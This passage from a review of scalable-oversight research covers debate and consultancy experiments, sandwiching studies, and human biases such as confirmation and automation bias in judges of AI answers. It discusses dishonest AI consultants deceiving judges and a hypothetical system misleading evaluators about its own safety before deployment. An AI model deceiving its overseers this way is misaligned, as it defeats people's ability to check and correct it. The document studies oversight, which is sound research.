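Open consultancy is closer to everyday use of AI and is a harder baseline for debate to beat. If a model is right 90% of the time and judges of its debates are right 84% of the time, a developer would get more accurate labels by accepting all of the model's answers, but would also reward all of its mistakes. Researchers who use this baseline therefore need to report both the judge's accuracy and how many wrong answers the judge rejects.

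### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested debates with only one turn. They hired 14 experienced writers, who each argued for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters and attached one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the whole story.

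The workers judged some questions with the story alone, some with the quotations added, and some with the quotations and the arguments. With the story alone, they were right on 63% to 70% of questions, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Quotations raised this to 72% to 74%, and with the arguments as well it was 68% to 72%. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

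The writers had not replied to each other, so this may not have been much of a debate. In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues had ten writers add counter-arguments. The researchers kept only the better half of a pilot group of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgement. Judges who saw the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and abstained on the rest. Those who also saw the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers paid more for abstaining, the two groups were right 66.7% and 64.7% of the time, respectively. None of the differences between the groups was significant.

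Bad writing does not seem to explain this. Raters gave the arguments and counter-arguments more than seven out of ten on average, and most counter-arguments responded to the argument they were meant to attack. But the baseline was hard to beat because it already included the quotations and a quick look at the story. The experiments show that arguments added nothing to these, but a judge who has neither might still learn something from a debate.

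### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team and one was a master's student with experience of legal argument. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions between rounds and decided when to stop.

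Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, a difference that is just significant (p = 0.04). The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%, based on the debaters' own ratings of how clear-cut the questions were.

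The judges also reported how probable they thought each answer was, so their scores reflected confidence as well as accuracy. If a judge gave the correct answer probability *p* and asked for *t* extra rounds, the judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*. With no extra rounds, a judge scores 0 for being certain and right, −1 for saying 50%, and about −4.3 for being 95% sure of the wrong answer. The average was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Consultancy judges would on average have scored higher by saying 50% at the start and stopping, even though they picked the right answer 74% of the time. Their scores were low because they asked for many extra rounds and were too often confident when they were wrong.

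The mistakes in the two formats had different causes. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get important evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and there was no opponent to present it. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked one of their clear arguments (one debate could have several causes). Judges also stopped too early. A third of the mistaken debates ended after a single round or as soon as the judge had changed sides, so nobody could answer the judge's final reasoning.

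When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters and consultants with GPT-4, debate no longer had an advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less of the story than the humans had and repeated quotations it had already used. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time.

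The comparison between debate and consultancy was not perfectly controlled. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, and the group of debaters changed in between. The researchers report further checks that support the result, but it needed replication because the p-value was 0.04 and the participants included the researchers themselves.

### Model debaters and human judges

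In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with language models as the debaters. They recruited and trained 30 human judges, then kept 21 based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. Debates and consultancies had three rounds and at most 900 words in total. In the final test, judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

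Human judges were also good at knowing which of their debate verdicts to trust. When they read debates without taking part, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Developers could use this in training by discarding the doubtful verdicts. Confidence was less reliable in the earlier study by Michael and colleagues, where judges who were at least 95% confident in a human debate were right only 88% of the time.

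Khan and colleagues then tested the effect of making the debaters more persuasive. For each turn, they had one model write up to 16 arguments and a second model, without access to the story, pick the one it rated most likely to convince a judge. They didn't tell the second model which answer was correct. This selection made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Debaters on both sides became more persuasive, but those defending the correct answer gained more. Among consultants, those defending the wrong answer gained more, because no opponent contradicted them.

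Debate needs this pattern because training also selects for whatever convinces the judge. But Khan and colleagues measured it with model judges, so we can only guess whether people would benefit in the same way. The method also selects only among arguments that an existing model produces, while training can produce new kinds, including kinds of deception that nobody in these experiments tried.

### Why the results differ

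The successful experiments differed from the unsuccessful ones in several ways at once. Researchers have directly tested some of the possible explanations, mostly with model judges.

The number of turns is a weak explanation. Adding a second turn made no difference in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues. When Khan and colleagues varied the length of debates from one to six rounds, model judges did best after one or two. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), model judges were equally accurate after one and two turns. Michael and colleagues point out that their debaters never knew which round would be the last, so anyone who lied had to expect a reply. The comparisons above do not test this.

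Michael and colleagues also thought that letting the judge ask questions helped. When Khan and colleagues tested this with human judges, those who could speak after each round were exactly as accurate as those who only read the transcript. This is surprising because a judge's questions had cleared up confusion in Irving and Askell's debate about quantum computers. Perhaps a question about a story leaves less to misunderstand.

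**Access to the text** is a more promising explanation. Judges who can search the story need the debaters less, and they may learn more from skimming it than from reading the arguments. No experiment has randomly assigned human judges to a hidden or visible story and compared how much debate helps each group. Quotations from the story did help the online workers in the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues. Khan and colleagues gave model judges debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone.

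Given this result, the debaters' arguments may have contributed little to the 88%, or even lowered it. The 28-point gain over no help combines the effect of seeing parts of the story with the effect of hearing people argue about them. Competition still seems to matter, because consultants could also quote the story, and their judges did worse. Debate may have helped in these experiments mainly by giving each side a reason to find the passages the other would rather leave out. Giving human judges the debaters' quotations without their arguments, while keeping the story hidden, would test this.

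The judges in the successful experiments also had more training or feedback than the online workers. But the online workers became only about four percentage points more accurate over time, whether or not they saw arguments, and the experienced judges in the two-turn experiment gained nothing from arguments either. None of these studies compared trained and untrained judges on the same debates.

There is better evidence for **debater skill** as an explanation. The selection experiment by Khan and colleagues varied skill directly, although with model judges. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right more often with human debaters (84%) than with GPT-4 (78%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Skill also doesn't easily explain the earlier failures, since the writers were professionals and raters thought their arguments were good.

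Filling gaps in the human evidence with results from models is risky. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate made people more accurate but gave most weaker models no comparable gain.

### When the judge can see everything

When a story is hidden from the judge, a single quotation can supply the missing information. A more capable AI system might instead be better at reasoning about facts that everyone can see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) studied this by having weaker models judge stronger ones on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. Carro and colleagues summarise its finding as that, when nothing is hidden, debate does not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

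In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that would predict when debate helps. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. Another copy of that model, the critic, decides whether it agrees. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

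They measured the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for wrong solutions combines the share of wrong solutions that the judge catches with the share of rejected solutions that are really wrong. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching score for correct solutions. If 74 out of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them has an accuracy of 74%. That judge's F1 is about 85% for correct solutions and zero for wrong ones, so the macro-F1 is only about 43%. In open consultancy, a judge who simply defers to the consultant can therefore look good on accuracy but will score poorly on macro-F1.

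Across five pairs of stronger and weaker models, debate raised macro-F1 by between 7 and 16 percentage points in three and made no difference in two. The gains came mainly from rejecting wrong solutions. Debate helped when two things were true:

- The critic was better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge was without any arguments.
- The judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

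In the pairs that benefited, the judges checked for themselves in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In one pair that did not benefit, the judge checked in 67% to 82% of such verdicts without a critic, but having a critic made it less careful, and it checked in only 16% to 31%. This judge also had little to gain from listening to its critic, because the critic was no better than the judge.

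Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Both parts of the condition failed together in the two unsuccessful pairs, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either part would be enough alone. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening made almost no difference. For labelling solutions, a single independent criticism was about as good as a full debate.

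The experiment is also a limited test of debate because it leaves out the case where a judge is most needed, which is when the critic might lie. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it thought was false, so the judges mostly faced honest mistakes. In the successful pairs, the judges ended up within three percentage points of the critic's own macro-F1. If developers could trust the critic, they could replace the judge with it and get nearly the same score.

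### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

The results on stories give some support to the claim behind Irving and colleagues' case for debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, debaters did better when defending the correct answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive. The advantage depends heavily on having an opponent. In consultancy, where liars had no opponent, they often fooled people, and more persuasive liars fooled model judges more often.

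But a debater who defends a wrong answer isn't necessarily lying. A liar believes that the claim is false, and a debater may sincerely believe a wrong answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, therefore tested the models' beliefs separately from the truth:

1. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, which have no agreed answer.
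2. They asked four models each question five times and again in different words, and dropped the questions on which any model changed its answer under rewording. This left 145.
3. They described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's answer, and asked the model which side it would like to defend.
4. The models debated each other, and a weaker model that was told to be objective picked the winner.

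Given a description of the judge, models tended to choose the side that judge would favour rather than the one they had given as their own answer. But they were more persuasive when they defended their own answer. Carro and colleagues take this to support the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The support is modest. A model's consistent answer is a reasonable sign of a belief, but not proof. The judge was also a language model and may have leaned towards the same answers as the debaters, which would make the "sincere" side win more often for reasons unrelated to lying. When another model directly compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated the ones against the debater's own answer as better, especially in clarity and relevance. A person who judges arguments by clarity and relevance might therefore favour the insincere one.

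The experiment supports only the conclusion that current models may be at a disadvantage when arguing against their own answers. Developers have trained these models to be helpful and honest, and Khan and colleagues found that they often conceded when defending a wrong answer. A model that had learned to deceive might not have this weakness. Even a solid result would not show that debate finds the truth, because on questions without agreed answers, nobody can calculate the judge's accuracy and two sincere debaters can both be wrong.

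The claim also depends on the subject. A debater can refute a lie about a story by finding the right line, but neither debater can find the faulty step in an obfuscated argument. Michael and colleagues did not find such arguments a significant problem in their debates, but these were about short texts that both debaters could search. The claim is plausible when one checkable fact can expose a lie, but much less secure when exposing it takes an investigation that neither debater can finish.

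### Questions with nothing to quote

The results on stories should carry over best to questions about a long document that both debaters can search and everyone accepts as the authority, such as what a contract says or whether a log records a certain event. The judge can rely on quotations there too. The results could carry over less well if the record is much longer, because a few sentences settled most of the story questions, while a conclusion about a large body of evidence may depend on hundreds of passages that mean little individually.

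Scientific questions are further from those tested in the experiments on stories. In a story, whatever the author wrote is true, so the judge only has to interpret it, but a genuine quotation from a scientific paper may report a mistaken result. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates in other fields could use other kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. These could replace quotations if the judge can trust them and the debaters can obtain them without too much effort or expense, but the experiments on stories don't test either condition.

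Some knowledge has no source to cite. Michael and colleagues mention expert intuition, practical know-how and complex patterns learned from many examples. A model may be right because of everything it absorbed in training, yet be unable to point to a fact that would convince a layperson. Khan and colleagues expect that, without verified evidence, the dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. Their test with model judges supports this: judges were least accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote.

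Moral and political questions also lack an authoritative text, and people usually come to them with opinions. Judges rarely had prior opinions about the story questions. In 91% of the debates and consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Their 84% accuracy figure is for judges who had no reason to prefer either side, so it is weak evidence of how accurate judges would be if they had already made up their minds.

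## Prior beliefs and deference to the system being judged

People who judge claims about medicine, politics or the safety of an AI system often have an opinion before they hear any arguments. Three biases can then affect the verdict. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, both when searching for evidence and when judging it. Belief bias is the tendency to call an argument logically valid because its conclusion is believable. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it. These biases can combine when a judge trusts a system, because the judge starts out believing its answer and may then read all later evidence as support for it.

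### Three biases and their evidence

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the classic experiment on confirmation bias. The researchers showed 48 undergraduates, some for and some against capital punishment, two supposed studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One study supported the student's own view and the other contradicted it. Both groups rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing, and the changes in belief they reported moved them further apart, even though they had read the same mixed evidence.

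The first half of this result, the uneven rating, has held up well. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation on two controversial issues. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, showed that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, look harder for ways to refute them, and so judge them weaker. A debate judge who does this holds the two debaters to different standards, perhaps without noticing.

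The second half, that mixed evidence pushes people's views further apart, has held up less well. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that polarization is real but infrequent. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) followed the 1979 procedure with nearly 700 people, measuring their views before and after. Among those with moderate views, each report that capital punishment reduces crime raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each report against it lowered belief about as much. People with extreme views did not move against the evidence either. This is fairly good news for debate, because it suggests that a judge with strong opinions will discount an unwelcome argument but is unlikely to move in the opposite direction.

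Belief bias affects how people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people to make such judgements. People accepted believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones, and the difference was largest when the logic was invalid. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues used similar puzzles as a side test in an oversight experiment (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). In one, all things that fly in the sky have lungs and airplanes do not have lungs, so airplanes do not fly in the sky. The argument is valid despite its absurd conclusion. In another, all desserts are sweet and cakes are sweet, so cakes are desserts. Few people would object to that conclusion, but it does not follow from the premises.

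Psychologists have replicated the 1983 finding many times and now argue mainly about its cause. The bias is a problem for any protocol that reduces a dispute to one small inference, as OpenAI's physics debates did. A judge who is asked whether a step follows may answer based on whether its conclusion sounds right.

A standard example of automation bias is a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. People with a mostly reliable automated aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than people without one did. They also often followed the aid's wrong instructions when accurate gauges contradicted them. In a 2017 review summarised by Recchia and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera report that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, and that it gets worse as mental load increases.

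### Reasonable trust and bias

Believing a good source is often sensible. Someone with strong grounds for a belief also has reason to doubt a study that contradicts it. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even polarization is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of evidence. Calling a judge biased therefore requires showing that the judge gave some evidence more or less weight than it deserved.

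Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, says how much weight that is. Suppose a system is right 75% of the time and a judge looks online for support for its answers. Support turns up for 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, since a wrong answer can still include many true statements. For 1,000 answers, this gives:

| | System is right | System is wrong | Share right |
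|---|---|---|---|
| Judge finds support | 675 | 175 | 79% |
| Judge finds no support | 75 | 75 | 50% |
| All answers | 750 | 250 | 75% |

Finding support should therefore raise the judge's confidence only from 75% to about 79%. In odds, the judge starts at 3 to 1 that the system is right and multiplies by 0.9/0.7, the rate at which support appears when the system is right divided by the rate when it is wrong. The result is about 3.9 to 1, or 79%.

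Now suppose the judge treats support as three times as likely if the system is right as if it is wrong. The odds become 9 to 1, or 90% confidence. If a second, independent search also finds support, the judge's confidence rises to 96%, when it should be 83%.

Both judges accept the answer and so get the same number of verdicts right, but they differ in how confident they are in wrong answers. Over the 250 wrong answers, the careful judge ends at 79% on 175 and at 50% on the other 75, for an average of 71%, down from 75% at the start. The judge who overrates support averages 78%, even if this judge gives failed searches their full weight. Whatever their starting level of trust, people who weigh evidence by how often it really turns up will, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers by looking into them.

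Even well-founded trust can be a problem in oversight, because a judge who accepts every answer will not catch the wrong ones.

### Sandwiching

An influential early experiment seemed to show that people could work with an unreliable model without simply deferring to it. It used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts check the answers only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both good and bad research.

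Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version, in which existing answer keys replaced the experts. Participants chatted with a model and then answered 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. One group worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. Another had five minutes per question on the long QuALITY stories, which was too short to read them. Average accuracy was as follows:

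| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants said they had learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They also reset the conversation and asked again to see whether the answer changed. For questions about the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

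The model had 52 billion parameters and was much weaker than current systems, so the accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest. The study also had only five participants per task. In each group, Bowman and colleagues excluded one person who did better alone than the model did, because the design requires participants who need help. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which encouraged people to try different strategies, but real overseers would not have this feedback.

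Participants still showed signs of trusting the model too much. Access to it raised their average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, which was more than their accuracy justified. On the 84 MMLU questions where their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded plausible, and did not think their results justified using the method in high-stakes situations.

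### A simpler explanation

In the 2026 version of their study, Recchia and colleagues re-examined the conversations from this experiment. On MMLU, longer conversations went with worse answers, the opposite of what one might expect if cross-examining the model had produced the gains. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. Each further message went with about 7% lower odds of being right. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. On the stories, conversation length made no difference.

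Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. As a rough calculation, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the others gets 57% right, which is what the participants scored alone. If this person instead accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, they get 76% right, close to the 75% that participants scored with the model. This may overestimate what deference can achieve, because questions that are hard for people may also be hard for models, but it shows that participants could have reached their score without catching any of the model's mistakes on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

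The conversation data are weaker evidence than they may appear, because people ask more about hard questions and are also more often wrong on them. Long conversations could therefore be associated with mistakes even if every message helped. The strategy also cannot explain the gains on the stories, where participants didn't have time to find the answers themselves but the model could help them find passages to check.

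For MMLU, though, deferring is a serious alternative explanation, and it would make the result a poor guide to the future. People who rely on their own knowledge where they have it and accept the model's answers everywhere else can beat the model only while they know things it doesn't. Once the model knows everything they know, their own answers add nothing, and they still accept its other answers unchecked.

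### Two experiments on difficult questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants would rarely know the answer to. Each question had two options, and the topics were contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language that very few people speak. In both experiments, the model was right on 75% of the questions, and the researchers told participants only that it was right most of the time.

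In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions after an open-ended conversation with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The instructions recommended techniques that had seemed to work in 2022, such as resetting the conversation to look for contradictions. Before the conversation, half the participants also read arguments written by the same model, one for each option. This was meant to reduce confirmation bias by making them consider both options.

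Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's original answer every time. Participants who had not read the two arguments scored 69%. Those who had read them scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's 75%.

Recchia and colleagues found that participants who read both sides moved less towards the model's answer and were more often right when that answer was wrong. Reading both sides may therefore have helped in the cases that matter most for oversight, but they had not planned this analysis, so it needs replication. Offering a £6 bonus for good questioning strategies made no significant difference.

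In 72 cases, a participant got the answer right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. This took skill, but it relied on the model's replies being inconsistent. A model whose false replies were consistent with each other, whether through deception or error, would leave fewer clues.

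The main experiment gave people much more time and let them look things up. It involved 106 freelancers in the UK, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks and earned $17.50 for each. For each question:

1. The participant gave a probability for each of the two options.
2. They read an answer and explanation written by a 2023 version of GPT-4, a stronger model, and gave new probabilities.
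3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI.
4. They gave final probabilities.

At the second step, half of the participants also received six research suggestions written by the same model. For example, one question was which of two Lojban sentences best translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." According to the model's output, one of them used the word for "scream". The suggestions were to look up both words and then check some less important points.

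The suggestions did not help. People were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without them, which was not a significant difference. One reason may be that many suggestions were poor. For the 12 questions the model got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the 67 participants in the first wave, those with suggestions did significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, in which Recchia and colleagues paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer and changed some instructions, but that wave had only 39 people.

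Accepting all of the model's answers would have scored 75%, so the participants gained no accuracy from hours of research. A separate group of ten people working without AI help averaged 73%. Their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Scores varied much less among the people who saw the model's answers, as one would expect if most of them were giving the same answers as the model and so repeating its mistakes. However, the researchers did not assign people to the small group at random, and ten people are too few for a firm comparison.

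### More confident after checking

The most worrying result was that participants became, on average, more confident in the model's answer after reading it, and more confident again after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when mistakes cost them money. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they did learn something.

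Some participants explained in writing why they had favoured the AI's answer. One had found nothing that specifically disputed it and so decided it must be correct. Another, answering a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Finding no mistake in an answer is evidence that there is none, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the searcher is to find a real mistake. If a non-expert would find a mistake in only one out of five wrong answers, and never sees one in a right answer, then finding none should raise their confidence that the answer is right from 75% to about 79%. For an expert who would find mistakes in four out of five wrong answers, it should rise to about 94%. Participants who had searched for 20 minutes in an unfamiliar field may have overestimated their ability to find mistakes.

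Recchia and colleagues describe the rise as confirmation bias. By the test from Bayes' rule, participants did give the evidence the wrong weight, because people who weighed it correctly would on average have lost confidence in the wrong answers. But they could have done so for reasons other than bias. They had no way of knowing how easy it is to find support for a wrong answer about surgery or evidence law, and the model got only 12 questions wrong, so those questions may have been unusually misleading. An experiment could separate bias from ignorance by showing the same search results to people who had seen the model's answer and people who had not, then comparing how much each group's confidence changed.

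For an overseer, both causes have the same effect, since developers would take the final confidence as a sign that someone had checked the answer. The remedies would differ, because practice with feedback might teach people how weak such support is, but a bias might persist even in people who know this.

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple protocols they tested, which used two-option questions and lay judges. They did not test a full debate, and expert judges might be less prone to the bias because they would find the answers easier to evaluate. The model's age is another limitation. A current model would probably write better research suggestions, but it would also be right more often and justify its mistakes more convincingly, so people would have more reason to defer to it.

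### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject people do have opinions about. From a pool of 650 people, they selected 34 who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. The participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical ones. The researchers took the correct verdicts from a dataset of 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles.

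Each participant first gave a verdict and a confidence rating. In a debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o model then argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, using sources the researchers supplied, and the participant could question either copy. In a consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned verdict. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The human results are about COVID-19 alone, because only language models judged the study's climate claims.

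| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points for both sceptics and people with mainstream views. Consultancy slightly improved sceptics' accuracy but reduced that of people with mainstream views. People with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, which was a significant difference. For sceptics, the difference was about five points and not significant. Rahman and colleagues also tested directly whether the effect of debate differed between the groups, but the result was inconclusive (p = 0.13), so it is too early to say that debate works better for people with mainstream views.

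The consultancy results also show whether judges were being stubborn or too trusting:

| Judge's first verdict | Consultant argued for | Judges who were right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The right verdict | 90% |
| Wrong | The right verdict | 75% |
| Right | The wrong verdict | 49% |
| Wrong | The wrong verdict | 19% |

In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, deference seems to have done more damage than attachment to prior beliefs, although the researchers conclude that judges often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them. When a consultant argued against judges who had started out right, about half kept their correct verdict and half gave it up. Across all the consultancies, judges finished on the consultant's side about 73% of the time, even though the consultant was right only about half the time. Adding an opponent mainly protected judges from being talked out of the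 truth. People with mainstream views were talked out of it in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies.

Debate was less successful at correcting judges who were confident in a wrong verdict. Of the judges who began wrong with low confidence, 62% were right after the debate, compared with only 33% of those who began wrong with high confidence. Part of this gap is reasonable, because a confident person should need more evidence to change sides, but these judges had no better grounds for their confidence than the others did. Judges were still overconfident after both debates and consultancies, especially when they said they were more than 80% sure, but they were less overconfident after debates.

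The experiment is a weaker test of how strong beliefs affect judgement than its subject suggests. Sceptics and people with mainstream views were almost equally accurate at the start, so their general outlook on the pandemic did little to predict how they would judge a particular claim. For example, someone can distrust vaccines and have no opinion about cloth masks. A harder test would use claims on which each group's outlook strongly inclines its members towards the wrong verdict.

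These results are compatible with those of Recchia and colleagues, because the judges had different reasons to trust the system. In the COVID-19 study, two copies of one model disagreed, and nobody told the judge which side the model would have taken if asked. In the experiments with difficult questions, the judge knew the model's own answer and knew that it was usually right. Debate also had an easier baseline to beat in the COVID-19 study. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a frontier model.

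### Expecting an answer

Judges can often guess the system's own answer, so hiding it from them does not always avoid the problem. Suppose a laboratory asks someone to decide whether a new system is safe to deploy. The system's answer will surely be that it is safe, and the judge knows this without reading it. The judge also knows that the system is very good at law, medicine and programming, and may work for an organisation that hopes to release it. Recchia and colleagues use the term "implicit consultancy" for cases like this, where the judge's belief about what the system would say has the same influence as hearing it.

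A judge's prior belief about the system can have a large effect on the verdict even if the judge treats both debaters fairly. Suppose the debate produces evidence that is four times as likely if the system is unsafe as if it is safe. A judge who started with no opinion, at odds of 1 to 1 that the system is safe, should end at 1 to 4, or 20%. A judge who started 95% sure that it is safe, at odds of 19 to 1, should end at 19 to 4, or about 83%. Both judges gave the same arguments the same weight, but only the first would stop the deployment.

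Whether the second judge is biased depends on where the 95% came from. It would be a reasonable prior if many similar systems had been thoroughly investigated and found safe. But if it came from the system's record on exam questions, the judge has confused ability with honesty. A system can answer almost every contract law question correctly and still have a reason to mislead people about itself. Confirmation bias would make things worse, because a judge who expects the system to be safe may also examine arguments that it is unsafe more harshly.

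Experiments with neutral judges, such as the one by Michael and colleagues, don't measure the effect of existing trust in the system. Recchia and colleagues propose that future studies show some judges the system's usual answer before the debate begins. If those judges catch fewer of its mistakes than judges who have not seen the answer, the difference shows how much protection the protocol loses when people already trust the system.

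## What people can report about their own reasons and preferences

A judge who trusts a system too much may sincerely give some other reason for siding with it. Researchers who believe that explanation will try to fix the wrong thing. Each of the three oversight proposals relies in a different place on introspection, the ability to observe one's own mental processes.

In amplification, a person has to write down steps that lead to an answer, and the obvious way to find them is to think about how they would reach it themselves. In debate, only the judge's verdict decides who wins, but an honest debater has to know which argument is persuading the judge in order to reply to it. Researchers also read judges' explanations to find out why a debate went wrong. Reward modelling treats a stated preference as a measurement, which assumes that the person really held the preference they reported.

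In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggested that people who can't explain their intuitions about values might still be able to judge particular cases, and that a model could learn from those judgements. They also suspected that people may answer better when asked what they prefer in light of a given argument than when asked only what they prefer. The first idea works only if people's preferences are fairly stable, and the second only if they can weigh the argument put to them.

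### Influences that people miss

Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known case against introspection in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

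In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a later answer to mind. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. These cues doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

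In a third study, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warmly and half saw him act coldly. Those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms more irritating. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and said that the accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him. A judge who finds one debater more pleasant could make the same mistake about the quality of that debater's arguments.

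Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons apply a theory about what usually causes such a choice, rather than looking inward. Someone explaining why they preferred some stockings might therefore cite softness rather than position, because softness is a more plausible reason. On this account, people give the right reason only when the true cause is noticeable and plausible, in which case a stranger could have guessed it just as well.

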